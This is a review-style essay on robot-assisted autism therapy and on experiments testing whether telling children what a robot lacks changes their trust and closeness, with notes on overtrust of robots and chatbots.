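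Both theories explain the robot's appeal by its differences from a person, so a therapist who accepted them would have no particular reason to introduce it as a friend. Some evidence suggests that predictability matters. *A Long-Term Engagement with a Social Robot for Autism Therapy* (Rakhymbayeva, Amirova and Sandygulova, 2021) found that 11 children were more engaged in sessions with familiar activities than with unfamiliar ones. But the therapist chose activities to suit each child, so the familiar ones may also have been the ones the child liked.

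The robot's role in therapy varies. It may prompt a child and reward the right response, like the robotic ball in Kostrubiec and Kruck's study, which lit up blue when the child could touch it and spun or flashed as a reward. It may model actions for children to imitate, as when Rakhymbayeva and colleagues programmed the humanoid robot NAO to clap, yawn and send kisses. NAO also acted as a mediator by asking the children to repeat these actions with a parent or therapist. A robot can be a playmate too. In *Effects of Parental Involvement in Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy*, Amirova, Rakhymbayeva and colleagues (2022) gave NAO lines such as "let's play together" and had it use the informal word for "you", as one child would to another.

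Only the playmate role clearly presents the robot as a companion, and even a robot playmate is rarely alone with the child. In *The use of social robots with children and young people*, Kouroupa, Laws and colleagues (2022) reviewed 40 studies. In 38 of them, the robot acted as a go-between for the child and an adult, who typically controlled it from a computer.

### Who does what in a session

*Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism* (van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues, 2021) describes adding the NAO robot to pivotal response treatment at seven Dutch clinics. In this therapy, a child who tries to communicate is rewarded with what they were trying to get. Each 45-minute session included the child, a parent, a therapist and the robot, which the therapist controlled.

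Suppose a boy is learning to ask for help. The therapist has NAO start a game that the boy can't finish alone. If he says nothing, the therapist makes NAO give him a hint, such as the first words of the question. As soon as he asks, or makes a fair attempt, NAO helps him and the game goes on. His mother watches. After 15 minutes NAO's part ends, and she practises the same technique with her son while the therapist coaches her.

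The programme had 14 of these sessions, plus four for parents alone and two for teachers. A child spent at most three and a half hours with the robot over 20 weeks, less than a quarter of the planned treatment time. Children can grow fond of a robot in less time than that, but most of this therapy took place between people.

### What the pooled trials found

Kouroupa and colleagues reviewed 40 studies, 17 of them randomised trials, with an average of about ten autistic children per study. They could combine 12 of the trials, which included 346 children. The children who worked with robots did better on social skills than the comparison group by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would put the average child in the robot group ahead of about 64% of the comparison group. The results for emotional and motor skills were too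 uncertain to show a benefit.

Children in most comparison groups did similar activities with a human therapist, so extra adult attention probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The assessors' expectations might explain it, because in 38 of the 40 studies they knew which treatment the children had received. The benefit appeared mainly in clinics, and the few trials in homes and schools showed no clear effect.

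Across the 12 trials, children who spent more hours with a robot didn't improve detectably more than children who spent fewer. If a growing friendship caused the benefit, we might expect more time together to increase it. This is weak evidence against that explanation, though, because 12 small trials could easily miss such a pattern and none of them set out to test it.

A newer analysis by Kim and Jeon (2026), *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, combined five randomised trials with 151 autistic children and found an average gain of 0.45 standard deviations in social and communication skills. This is larger than the earlier estimate, but the confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 1.42, so the result is compatible with no benefit or even harm. Results varied across the trials, and Kim and Jeon used a method that allows for more uncertainty when there are few trials. They rated the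 certainty of the evidence as very low.

*Application of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Social and Psychological Enhancement of Students* (Tsapanou, Bouka and colleagues, 2025) reviews some larger individual trials since 2020. In a Greek trial of 51 children, those who had NAO in their sessions and those who had only human therapists both improved, and the robot group did particularly well at recognising emotions. In a Hong Kong trial of 60 children, those who worked with NAO started more social interactions than a control group. Tsapanou and colleagues still describe the samples as small and the interventions as short, and the Greek researchers did no follow-up.

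### Parents' ratings and blinded ratings

The Dutch trial is useful because it compared the same therapy with and without a robot, and some raters didn't know which treatment a child had received. Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues assigned 73 children aged 3 to 8 to therapy with the robot NAO, the same therapy without it, or the clinics' usual care. For each of four measures, the table gives the share of children in each group who clearly improved.

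| Who rated the child, and when | With robot | Without robot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 12 weeks after treatment | 50% | 12% | 20% |
| Teachers, 12 weeks after treatment | 37% | 17% | 22% |
| Blinded psychiatrists, 12 weeks after treatment | 71% | 48% | 46% |
| Blinded clinicians testing autism symptoms, end of treatment | 64% | 14% | 22% |

The robot group did better on every measure, but only the differences in the parents' ratings and the symptom test were statistically significant. With about 25 children in each group, the trial could have been too small to detect real differences on the other two measures. The parents knew whether their child had worked with a robot, and a family that enjoyed the robot may have been inclined to see progress. The psychiatrists never met the children and relied on reports from each child's therapist.

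The symptom test result is the hardest to dismiss because a clinician who doesn't know the child's treatment plays and talks with the child and scores what happens, with no robot present. The result suggests that something the children gained carried over to their interactions with a person. However, the researchers had trained only one of the 13 therapists, a lead author of the trial, to operate NAO. The robot group may have done better partly because of that therapist.

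Better coaching of parents is a less likely explanation. By the end, parents in the robot group carried out the technique correctly 20% of the time in filmed sessions, compared with 36% in the group without it. The two groups of children also didn't differ in how often they started an exchange with a therapist unprompted, which would be surprising if the robot had made them generally more sociable.

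### Which gains carried over to people

In *Improving social skills in children with ASD* (2018), Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues put an early version of the tabletop robot Jibo in the homes of 12 autistic children for a month. The children, aged 6 to 12, played with the robot and a caregiver for about half an hour a day. The robot ran without an operator. In one game, the child built a rocket on a screen while the caregiver looked away, then had to explain to the caregiver how to build an identical one. The robot also looked at the child, then the screen, then the caregiver, to encourage the child to follow its gaze.

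A researcher tested the children away from the robot on joint attention, the ability to share interest in something with another person, for example by following their gaze. The nine children with complete results scored an average of 16.9 a month before the robot arrived and 15.7 on the day it did. Their average rose to 20.9 at the end of the month with the robot and fell to 18.2 a month after it left. About half of the gain remained by then, but it was no longer statistically significant. Caregivers also reported that the children made more eye contact with them and with other people.

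These improvements appeared in the children's interactions with people, which are what the therapy aims to improve. But the study had no control group, and the children may have done better partly because they had taken the test before. A month of daily games with a parent could also have helped without a robot. Scassellati and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the robot's contribution from that of the games and the rest of the system.

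Kostrubiec and Kruck did make such a comparison, and the robotic ball did worse than an ordinary one. Special educators in France used each ball in some sessions to teach autistic children with severe learning disabilities to make requests and take turns. Twenty children started the lessons and eight completed them. The children reacted more happily to the robot's lights and movements than to an educator's praise. But with the robot, they looked at the toy much more than at the educator, and they pointed, smiled and made other friendly approaches to people less often than with the ordinary ball. This pattern was stronger in children with more severe symptoms, but that link is very tentative because there were so few children.

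*Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* (Robinson, Cottier and Kavanagh, 2019) summarises nine randomised trials with autistic children, and their results are also mixed. In one trial, 24 children each spent time with a robot dinosaur, an adult and a computer game, while a second adult kept them company. They spoke to this second adult most when playing with the dinosaur. In another trial, 36 children spent eight weeks in one of three groups: robot games, singing and movement games led by a person, or tabletop activities. Compared with the singing group, the robot group paid less attention to the people in the room, spoke to them less on their own initiative, and seemed less happy in the middle and later sessions.

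One explanation is that a robot draws children towards people only when the activity requires another person. A child can't win the rocket game without talking to a parent, but can enjoy a flashing ball while ignoring the teacher who holds the controls. If that is right, the design of the game may matter more than how fond the child is of the robot, and a popular robot could make matters worse by taking the child's attention away from people.

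### A dog and a robot dog

Most people consider a dog a companion, so comparing one with a robot dog seems like a direct way to test whether companionship helps. *A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot dog-assisted* (Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen, 2025) made this comparison with 65 children aged 7 to 16 who had autism or Down syndrome. Five weekly sessions with a therapy dog were given to 24 children, 21 had matching sessions with a robot dog called CHiP, and 20 had no treatment. In the sessions, the children gave commands, acted out emotions and led the dog or robot through an obstacle course they had built. CHiP could follow a child around, bark, give a "kiss" and act angry when pushed.

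According to their parents, the children who worked with real dogs improved most in emotional attunement, such as comforting someone who is sad, and possibly in controlling their emotions. The groups didn't differ reliably in social confidence, conversation, understanding of social situations or interest in other people. Children who had sessions with the robot dog did no better than children who had no sessions. Three small Portuguese studies in the review by Kouroupa and colleagues also found better results with a living dog than with a robot one.

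This gives some support to the view that a partner who really responds to a child offers something an imitation doesn't, but it is weaker evidence about whether children need to believe in the companion. The parents knew which dog their child had met, and the researchers recruited the robot-dog group separately and later, so assignment was not purely random. One of the researchers ran the robot sessions at a university, while experienced dog therapists ran the real-dog sessions near the children's homes. Real dogs are also warm, furry and much better than CHiP at reacting to what a child does. A child might have found the dog more rewarding for these reasons, even while understanding that CHiP was a machine.

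### From a robot's role to its frame

None of these trials varied how an adult introduced the robot. In the randomised trials that Kouroupa and colleagues reviewed, the comparison groups worked with a human therapist, a parent or a computer, did other activities, or waited their turn. Amirova and colleagues scripted the NAO robot as a peer for every child, so their results can't show whether the children would have responded differently to a robot that presented itself as a machine.

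Any conclusion about framing therefore has to be inferred from the robot's role, which may not match how the robot is presented or how the child sees it. A child may consider the ball that hands out rewards a friend, and a therapist can introduce a robot playmate as a machine for playing games.

The closest comparison is a trial outside autism, described by Robinson and colleagues, in which 28 Dutch children with type 1 diabetes either took quizzes about their condition with the NAO robot or had their usual care. NAO was neutral with some children, while with others its eyes glowed in the child's favourite colour and it used the child's name and mentioned a favourite activity. Children with the personal version smiled at it more, chose to play more rounds in the last session and more often wanted to come back. The two robot groups together learned more about diabetes than the group without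 a robot, but the review reports no difference in knowledge between the personal and neutral versions. With eight or nine children in each robot group, a difference could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result fits the idea that friendliness does more to keep children practising than to improve what they learn from the practice.

The robot's appearance can matter as well. In an Italian trial that Tsapanou and colleagues describe, 45 autistic children trained with either iCub, a humanoid robot, or Cozmo, a small toy robot. Those who worked with iCub improved more in understanding what other people think and feel. Because the researchers varied the robot itself, this result doesn't show that presenting a robot as a toy reduces the benefit. A humanoid can point, turn its head and show where it is looking, and these abilities are useful in such lessons whatever a therapist calls the robot.

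*Psychological perspectives on robotic assisted pivotal response treatment in autism* compares a robot called Pepper with a human instructor. Both helped children make progress and feel good, apparently in different ways. The robot was novel and consistent, while the instructor could build a relationship with the child and adapt to their needs. If this holds more widely, adults may be able to provide the relationship in robot therapy, and the robot wouldn't need to pose as a friend.

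### Keeping an adult present and letting the robot go

None of the trials described here measured emotional dependence, but several limited the opportunity for it. Scassellati and colleagues allowed one session a day of no more than 30 minutes. In the Dutch trial, the robot's part of the session ended after 15 minutes and the parent took over. However much a child in either programme liked the robot, he could not turn to it whenever he was upset.

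An adult's presence may also redirect a child's interest. In an analysis of the Dutch robot sessions, reviewed in *Parental involvement in robot-mediated intervention*, children paid more attention to other people, particularly their parents, as the programme went on. Their attention to the therapist alone did not change. The parents were gradually learning to do what the robot did, which may be why the children became more interested in them.

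A parent's presence alone may not be enough. Amirova and colleagues compared sessions with and without parents for 16 children and found no consistent difference in how the children behaved. The parents had no set task. Some prompted their child and others just watched, and a therapist was present in every session.

Behavioural therapists routinely use fading, which means withdrawing help step by step as a child learns. Kostrubiec and Kruck's lessons on making requests withdrew prompts in this way. At first, a child only had to look at the robotic ball or touch it. Later, the child had to hold the switched-off ball out to an adult, who turned it on, and in the last lesson the child had to do this without being prompted. The toy stayed in the lessons, but the child came to need another person to use it. That seems a sensible way to prevent a child from preferring the toy's company, although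 five of the 20 children had to stop before finishing these lessons.

Whether to fade out the robot itself is harder to judge. Amirova and colleagues mention parents who feared that a child might feel abandoned if a robot stopped the therapy after long use. A gradual goodbye would presumably be kinder than an abrupt one. But in the home study, the children's gains shrank after the robot left. In the Dutch trial, the robot group's advantage in the parents' ratings was clearer 12 weeks after treatment than when it ended. However, those parents had spent months learning a technique they could use at home, and some families had other treatment in the meantime. To find out whether fading protects the gains, researchers would have to compare children who lose the robot all at once with children who see it gradually less while practising more with people.

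### False friends and play money

The philosopher Alexis Elder asks in *Robot Friends for Autistic Children* (2017) whether such robots are more like Monopoly money or counterfeit currency. The comparison goes back to Aristotle, who thought that faking friendship is worse than forging coins because friendship is worth more. Counterfeit money harms whoever accepts it in good faith, but Monopoly money can teach a child to count change without harming anyone, since the players know it buys nothing outside the game.

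By this reasoning, a robot that lets a boy practise friendship is harmless as long as he knows he is practising. If he takes the robot for a real friend, he is worse off even if he is happy, because he wrongly believes that it cares about him. Autistic children may be especially likely to make this mistake, because some are lonely and some find it hard to tell real friendliness from pretence.

The argument supports something like the toy frame rather than a ban on the robots. But that frame may be difficult to use, because many autistic children engage in less pretend play than other children. A therapist who says "let's pretend NAO is your friend" may need to check how the child understood this, or say plainly that NAO is a machine for practising with. Whether any of the children in these trials had a false friend in Elder's sense depends on what they believed, but the trials focused on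 their behaviour.

The anthropologist Kathleen Richardson objects to an assumption behind much of this research, that autistic children relate more easily to things than to people. According to Amirova and colleagues, Richardson and colleagues (2018) observed that autistic children preferred to be with their caregivers during robot sessions, and went back to the people close to them when the novelty wore off. If that is typical, robots may be less necessary than the theories about social reward imply, and would be less likely to displace a child's family. The enthusiasm for robots that many researchers report in these children doesn't refute Richardson, because a child can like robots and still love his parents more.

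Clinicians and researchers who use robots often reply that the robot is an assistant. Amirova and colleagues write that robots can't replace people and should mediate between the child and others, and they cite research in which parents saw robots as instructors more than companions. Yet their own robot talked like another child, which shows how easily a programme can present a robot as a companion while officially rejecting that role. In research before Van Der Steen and colleagues' study, therapists who work with animals thought a robot dog could help a child with an allergy or a fear of dogs, but couldn't replace the comfort of a real one.

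Despite the disappointing results, 87% of the French educators in Kostrubiec and Kruck's survey were satisfied with the robot, and 73% thought it added substantial value. However, 67% had been tempted to give up, mostly because of technical problems. The educators' satisfaction is evidence against the complaint that robots are useless in practice, but it doesn't address Elder's concern, because a teacher can be pleased with a lesson that a child misunderstands.

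Only three of the 40 studies that Kouroupa and colleagues reviewed used autistic children's reports about themselves. The autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued in *On the ontological status of autism* (2012) that misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people come from both sides. His argument, though not about robots, casts doubt on therapy that expects only the autistic child to change. Six of the 40 studies aimed to increase eye contact, which some autistic people find uncomfortable, so a robot could count as a success even if the child would rather have looked away.

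### Why other children may respond differently

The case for these robots depends on features of autism. A child who already finds people rewarding and easy to read has less to gain from a simpler partner, and can usually practise taking turns with friends. For that child, time with a robot might replace better practice. Autistic children also differ greatly from one another. The Dutch trial admitted only children with an IQ of at least 70, and all the children in the home study scored at least that high on a nonverbal test. Most participants across the field were boys. Kostrubiec and Kruck's results also suggest that a robot may distract the children who need the most help.

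The trials also measured social skills. They didn't test whether children act on a robot's wrong answers or trust it with secrets, so they can't show whether presenting a robot in a way that suits therapy would limit misplaced reliance.

The technology has also changed. Robinson and colleagues found no trial in which a robot spontaneously adapted its words to what a participant had said. The robots followed scripts or an operator's commands, which made them predictable. A toy that runs on a language model can word its answer differently every time, so it may lack the predictability that appealed to autism therapists. The seven-year-old with a talking device in her bedroom also has no therapist to choose the game, and her device needn't stop after 15 minutes so that her father can take over.

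## Does telling children what a robot lacks change their trust?

None of the autism trials varied what an adult told the child about the robot. Several studies with other children did, and their results seem to conflict. In the earliest, children learned how a robot worked and still treated it as a companion. In a later one, an adult repeatedly told children that a robot couldn't think or feel, and they trusted it less but felt about as close to it. When a robot said such things about itself, children both trusted it less and felt less close to it. None of these studies used a language-model chatbot.

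### Showing children the machinery

In *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues describe introducing 60 children to two robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the summer of 2001. Cog was a humanoid torso that turned towards people and copied their arm movements. Thirty children first played with it alone. Brian Scassellati, its chief developer, then showed them the computers that ran Cog and a monitor displaying what its cameras saw, answered their questions and let them control its movements.

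The team expected this to make Cog seem less like a living being, but it had "very little visible effect". A nine-year-old they call Blair had said that Cog was alive because it moved by itself. After steering it from a computer, she said it felt even more alive, perhaps because she got to move it. She also thought that losing an arm had hurt its feelings. The researchers compare their explanation to telling a child that her best friend's mind consists of electrical impulses and chemical reactions, which she may well believe without having any reason to end the friendship.

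A few children came to see the robot more as a mechanism, but they had been inclined to see it that way from the start.

Turkle and colleagues call the work exploratory. All 30 children heard the explanation, so there was no comparison group, and a modest change in belief could easily have gone unnoticed in the interviews. The explanation was also about cameras and computers, and children often think a lifeless machine can have feelings, so learning how Cog's cameras worked gave Blair little reason to doubt that the robot could be hurt.

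### "Your new friend" or "the robot"

*Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent* (Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways of introducing Tega, the fluffy storytelling robot, to 22 children aged 3 to 7. With some children, the experimenter called Tega "your new friend" and said that the child and Tega would play together. With the others, the experimenter called it "the robot" and "it". A hidden operator then ran the same session for every child. Tega asked about the child's favourite colour, looked at odd pictures with the child, such as an elephant driving a car, and led a sorting game.

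The introduction made no detectable difference to what the children said about Tega. About three-quarters of them thought it could think, and all of them thought it could be happy. But during the pictures, children in the "robot" group looked at Tega more, 46% of the time compared with 34% in the "friend" group. During one of Tega's turns in the sorting game, the "friend" group looked at it more, 49% of the time compared with 20%.

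Kory Westlund and colleagues suggest that a machine was more of a novelty during the picture task, and that children look at a social partner when a game involves conversation. Both ideas are plausible, and both results were in the direction the researchers had predicted: they expected the "friend" group to look at Tega more in general, but to look more at the pictures during the picture task. However, both gaze results only just passed the usual 5% threshold for significance. The researchers also compared the children's gaze at other points, as well as their speech, smiles, laughter and manners, and they don't mention correcting for the number of comparisons. If researchers make 20 independent comparisons and the introduction affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass that threshold.

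The parents' comments differed more clearly. Six of the 11 parents in the "friend" group said, unprompted, that their child had been less shy or more talkative than usual, and no parent in the other group did. But the recordings showed no reliable difference in how much the children talked.

The matching answers about Tega's mind are weak evidence too. With about 11 children in each group, the study was likely to detect only very large differences, of around 1.25 standard deviations or more. Also, nobody introducing Tega to the "robot" group said that it had no feelings, and hearing an adult call a robot "it" teaches a child almost nothing new.

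### Fourteen interruptions

Van Straten and colleagues told children much more. They randomly assigned 144 Dutch children aged 8 and 9 to two groups of 72. Each child spent about 12 minutes with the NAO robot, which mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. A woman sat beside them and interrupted 14 times.

In one group, she explained what robots lack. When NAO asked about the child's favourite colour, she said that machines don't like or dislike anything. When it asked a question about fries and pancakes, she told the child to answer "pizza", and NAO couldn't respond properly. Later she turned it to face the wrong way, and it kept talking to nobody. In the other group, her remarks were just as long but had nothing to do with robots. For instance, she said that there are more colours than anyone could think of. NAO said the same things in both groups.

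A second researcher then asked each child to rate statements about NAO from 1 to 5. The last column of the table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations, which makes the scales easier to compare.

| What the children rated | Told what NAO lacks | Not told | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can think, choose and have emotions | 1.60 | 3.53 | 2.98 |
| It is alive | 1.79 | 2.95 | 1.35 |
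| It is like me | 1.89 | 2.74 | 1.19 |
| Trust | 3.89 | 4.33 | 0.58 |
| Talking to it felt like being with a person | 3.46 | 3.78 | 0.37 |
| Closeness | 3.75 | 3.89 | 0.19 |

The figure for trust, about 0.58, is the gap between the two averages (0.44 points) divided by the typical spread of the scores (0.76). That spread is the square root of the average of the two squared standard deviations, which were 0.94 among the children who were told what the robot lacks and 0.53 among the rest. The figure for closeness, about 0.19, is a gap of 0.14 divided by a spread of 0.73.

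If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the average child who heard the explanations would have a lower trust score for NAO than about 72% of the other group. For closeness, the figure would be 58%, where 50% means no difference. But trust scores varied much more among the children who heard the explanations, so some of them may have lost a good deal of trust while others lost hardly any.

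The difference in closeness was not statistically significant, but closeness could still have fallen nearly as much as trust. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 0.5 standard deviations to a rise of about 0.1. The researchers also didn't test whether trust fell more than closeness did.

The largest difference was on statements that closely matched what the woman had said. She told the children that NAO couldn't think for itself, and they later rated the statement "Nao can think for itself", so some may simply have repeated what they had heard. Van Straten and colleagues anticipated this and added a second scale with different wording, on which the difference was also very large (2.15). Repetition explains the fall in trust less well, because the trust questions were about honesty and secrets, which she never mentioned.

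The children also placed NAO on a line from 1 (a human) to 9 (a machine). The average was 5.03 without the explanations and 6.00 with them. Even after 14 interruptions, most children apparently still put the robot between a human and a machine.

Van Straten and colleagues offer two reasons why trust might have fallen. The children may have believed less in NAO's honesty and goodwill, or they may have felt that it had kept quiet about its limits until the woman revealed them. The interruptions themselves may also have lowered trust. In one group the woman undermined the robot 14 times, while in the other she chatted along with it, and almost anyone would seem less trustworthy after being undermined that often.

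### When the robot describes itself

*Transparent robots* (2023), from the same research group, tested the effect of having the robot itself give the explanation. The robot told some of the 276 children, aged 8 to 10, that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. Those children trusted it less and felt less close to it than the others who interacted with it.

The result weakens two of the explanations for the earlier fall in trust, that the robot seemed to be hiding its limits and that an adult contradicted it. This robot announced its limits itself, no adult contradicted it, and trust still fell. If admitting its limits made the robot seem more honest to children, the effect was too small to prevent the fall.

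The researchers also found that children who heard the information anthropomorphised the robot less, which statistically accounted for at least part of the drop in both closeness and trust. This doesn't fit well with van Straten and colleagues' 2020 conclusion that children's feelings of friendship are independent of how they perceive the robot. But the researchers varied only what the robot said, so children who warmed to it less for some other reason may also have rated it as less human.

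The two results for closeness may not conflict. Suppose that hearing what a robot lacks lowers closeness by 0.3 standard deviations, whoever says it. An experiment with 276 children in two equal groups would detect this effect about 70% of the time, and one with 144 children about 43%. The same effect could easily produce a significant fall in 2023 and a non-significant one in 2020.

### Age, repetition or content?

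The experiments with two groups directly compared children who heard the robot called a "friend" with children who heard it called a "robot", or children who were told what it lacks with children who were not. Claims that repeated explanations work better than one introduction, or that a robot's own words reduce closeness more than an adult's, rely on comparing children from different studies, who also differed in other ways.

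Age might explain why the introductions to Tega made no difference to what the children believed. *Child-Robot Relationship Formation* concluded that younger children anthropomorphise robots more and are less sensitive to how a robot interacts with them. Van Straten and colleagues expected explanations to work at 8 or 9 because children of that age get better at telling what is real in the media. But age can't easily explain the result with Cog. Blair was 9, and Turkle and colleagues give their participants' ages as 8 to 13, although they also describe several children of 5 to 7.

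The amount of explanation differed too. The experimenter introduced Tega once, but the woman with NAO interrupted throughout the session. However, the children who met Cog had a thorough demonstration and a turn at the controls, so a lack of explanation wasn't the problem there.

How the researchers asked about children's beliefs may also have affected the results. Van Straten and colleagues point out that the children who met Cog answered open questions, while those who met Tega chose between two answers. Either method could miss a change that a five-point scale would detect.

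Van Straten and colleagues also suggest that what the children were told may have been crucial. Children in the earlier studies mainly heard that robots were machines, while children in theirs heard that NAO couldn't think or feel. This difference would explain the results for both Cog and Tega, and it fits what children generally believe about machines. But their experiment can't confirm it, because the woman also talked about plastic, wires and stored sentences.

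*The wizard and I* (2022) tested whether 168 children aged 7 to 10 responded differently to a NAO robot when they knew a person was controlling it. The researchers let some children see the person operating NAO and hid this from the others. The children who knew thought NAO was less autonomous and less humanlike, but the effect on closeness or trust was too small to detect, if there was one. The researchers also varied whether NAO described itself. Children saw NAO as less similar to themselves when it did, but self-description had no detectable effect on closeness or trust.

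In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) directly compared the effects of lacking different capacities. In one experiment, 96 children aged 6 to 9 saw pictures of four NAO robots that differed only in colour. The researchers told each child what each robot could and couldn't do, checked that the child had understood, and asked for ratings from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot").

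| The robot has | Want it as a friend | It is nice | It is smart | Want to learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, but no feelings | 2.03 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.02 |
| Emotions only | 1.98 | 2.45 | 1.51 | 1.62 |
| Bodily feelings only | 1.75 | 2.02 | 1.34 | 1.51 |
| None of these | 1.27 | 1.56 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

The children wanted to be friends with the thinking robot about as much as with the emotional one, even though they had just heard that the thinking robot couldn't feel anything. Only the robot with no capacities got low ratings on every question. The explanations about NAO ruled out both thought and feeling, and they might have reduced trust less if they had ruled out only feeling. But the children who rated the four robots never met one, and because each child rated all four, the robot with no capacities probably looked worse.

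The father with the talking device can tell his daughter that it is good at working things out but doesn't miss her, and she may like it just as much. But she may also believe its answers more. In another experiment by Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, two robots gave different made-up names for the same object. Children from about seven and a half tended to accept the thinking robot's answer over the emotional robot's.

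### Who should give the explanation?

None of these experiments had an adult and a robot give the same explanation to comparable children. In 2020, van Straten and colleagues had an adult give it because people generally find a person more credible than a robot. They also saw a paradox in using NAO, since a robot that explains its lack of self-awareness seems self-aware. The 2023 result suggests that this paradox isn't much of an obstacle in practice, because the robot's own explanation did change how children saw it.

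The adults in these experiments were researchers the children barely knew. Kory Westlund and colleagues suspect that children would respond more strongly to an introduction from a parent, sibling or friend. The woman beside NAO also met questions with prepared replies such as "Shall we talk about that later?", so the children heard something closer to a lecture than a conversation. A parent can find out what a child took "it has no feelings" to mean, and explain again if the child now thinks the device is ill.

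But he isn't always there. If she asks the device at bedtime whether it was lonely, only the device can answer, and its answer needs to match what he told her. The 2020 experiment didn't test whether an explanation still works when the robot contradicts it, because NAO never claimed to have human capacities. Many commercial toys do claim to be a child's friend, and an explanation that worked with NAO could fail with them. It is probably best for a parent to explain first and for the device to say the same when asked, although none of these studies tested the combination.

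### Can the benefit survive honesty?

In 2021 Caroline van Straten, who led the 2020 experiment, completed a doctoral thesis on children's relationships with robots. In a University of Amsterdam article about it, she said it may be possible to get the potential benefits of these relationships without "deceiving" children about what robots can do. Her results gave this some support, since children who had heard all 14 explanations still averaged 3.75 out of 5 for closeness and 3.89 for trust.

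The fall in closeness in the 2023 experiment weakens the case but doesn't refute it. A child may feel slightly less close to a robot and still learn just as many words from it, or be just as glad of its company in hospital. The 2020 experiment didn't measure learning or comfort, so it can't show whether any benefit remained. It also lasted only 12 minutes, while a dancing robot was still a novelty, and playing with NAO was the only purpose of the visit. Van Straten and colleagues think children might respond differently in a lesson or a hospital.

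They also cite an objection from the critic Collins, who argues that we should consider the benefits people may get from believing that a robot is alive. If some comfort depends on that belief, telling people the truth will remove it. Whether that is a reason to deceive a child is an ethical question that more experiments won't settle.

The loss of trust may not have been a bad thing, since not confiding in NAO was a good decision. The children rated four statements: that they could trust NAO, that it could keep a secret, that it was honest and that it was trustworthy. Nobody had given them any reason to think it could keep a secret, and an assistant in the room was operating it. The researchers didn't tell the children about the operator until afterwards, even in the group that learned what NAO lacked.

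None of the four statements was about whether NAO gives correct answers. In the studies that *Child-Robot Relationship Formation* reviewed, whether children trusted robots differently from adults depended on the measure of trust. A child who doubts that NAO can keep a secret might still believe it when it says that a whale is a fish. To test this, the researchers could have had NAO make some false claims during the guessing game and counted how many the children accepted.

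### Trying it with a chatbot

The explanations from 2020 would not work for a toy that runs on a language model. The woman told children that NAO couldn't make up riddles or react to whatever came into their heads, but a toy with a language model can do both. If she told a child to answer "pizza", the toy would probably respond to that answer, for example by asking about toppings. The children could see for themselves that she was right about NAO, which may have been much of what persuaded them. Van Straten and colleagues expected that what counts as transparent information would change as robots improved.

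A chatbot's behaviour may also work against an explanation for longer, because it continues after the adult has stopped explaining. According to Jayathilake and Ma, children humanise language-model chatbots because of their humanlike personas, supportive companionship, help adapted to each child, and portrayal of non-human characters.

Kim and colleagues, who studied children making up stories with the cartoon panda Fluffo, suggest that brief debriefs about what a chatbot can and can't do could correct children's expectations without spoiling the fun. Their experiment didn't test this, since it varied who told stories with the child, not what the child heard about Fluffo. The courses that Ozturk and colleagues studied give reason for caution, because older students learned a lot about how chatbots work but were no less inclined to treat them as having feelings. However, the courses, like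 the demonstration of Cog, mostly explained the technology, so they don't show what would happen if someone directly addressed whether chatbots have feelings.

Explaining where the answers come from may have more effect on whether children trust them to be accurate. Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which children's trust in conversational agents changed most when the children learned where the agents got their information. An experiment with a chatbot could therefore give some children an explanation about feelings, others an explanation about sources and errors, and the rest neither. Instead of using the pizza trick, the adult could ask the chatbot something it often gets wrong, then look up the answer in a book with the child.

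## Does framing change how far people rely on answers?

A sceptic would tell the girl's father not to agonise over his words, because people respond to what a machine does, and the device will do the same things whatever he calls it. On this view, one sentence from him in the first week can hardly influence his daughter as much as hundreds of fluent, immediate answers to her questions.

### The case that a label hardly matters

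In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people treat computers socially, much as they treat one another. In one of their experiments, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as though to spare its feelings. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) describes later research showing that people apply social rules to computers after even minimal human-like signals, often without realising it. These users knew they were dealing with a computer. If a social response doesn't depend on a false belief, correcting the belief may not change the response.

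The evacuation experiment that Borenstein and colleagues describe seems to point the same way. Robinette and colleagues published it in 2016 as *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. The robot had just guided half of the 26 participants badly to a meeting room. When smoke filled the hallway and an alarm sounded, all 26 still followed it. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave by the door they had come in through.

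Children may be even easier to lead. Vollmer and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, gave people the easy task of picking which of several lines matched another in length. On some rounds, three small humanoid robots all gave the same wrong answer. Adults went along with wrong answers from a group of people but not from the robots. Eng and colleagues report people going along with a robot in a similar task, so the adult result may not be settled. Children aged 7 to 9 got 87% right when they were alone and 75% when the robots answered too, and about three-quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots'.

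All of this work predates language-model chatbots. None of these researchers varied the label, so their results can't show that labels have no effect. The evacuation robot did have a label, with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. People may have followed it as much because of those words as because of its behavior, which had included leading half of them astray. The children may also have repeated the robots' answers without believing them, in the same way that many children didn't challenge Robovie's remark about their orange shoes.

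### Three videos and a chatbot that contradicts itself

To test the sceptic's claim, researchers have to change how the AI is presented while keeping the AI itself the same. Chen and colleagues did this with their machine, tool and companion videos, each under five minutes long. In the first study, 470 adults with no specialist knowledge of AI rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired.

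The companion video raised cognitive and emotional ratings by half a point, but ratings of bodily capacities such as tiredness stayed close to the bottom of the scale whatever people watched. The video had mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the effect remained when the researchers left those out, so viewers were drawing some conclusions of their own. The machine and tool videos didn't detectably change what people believed about the models' minds.

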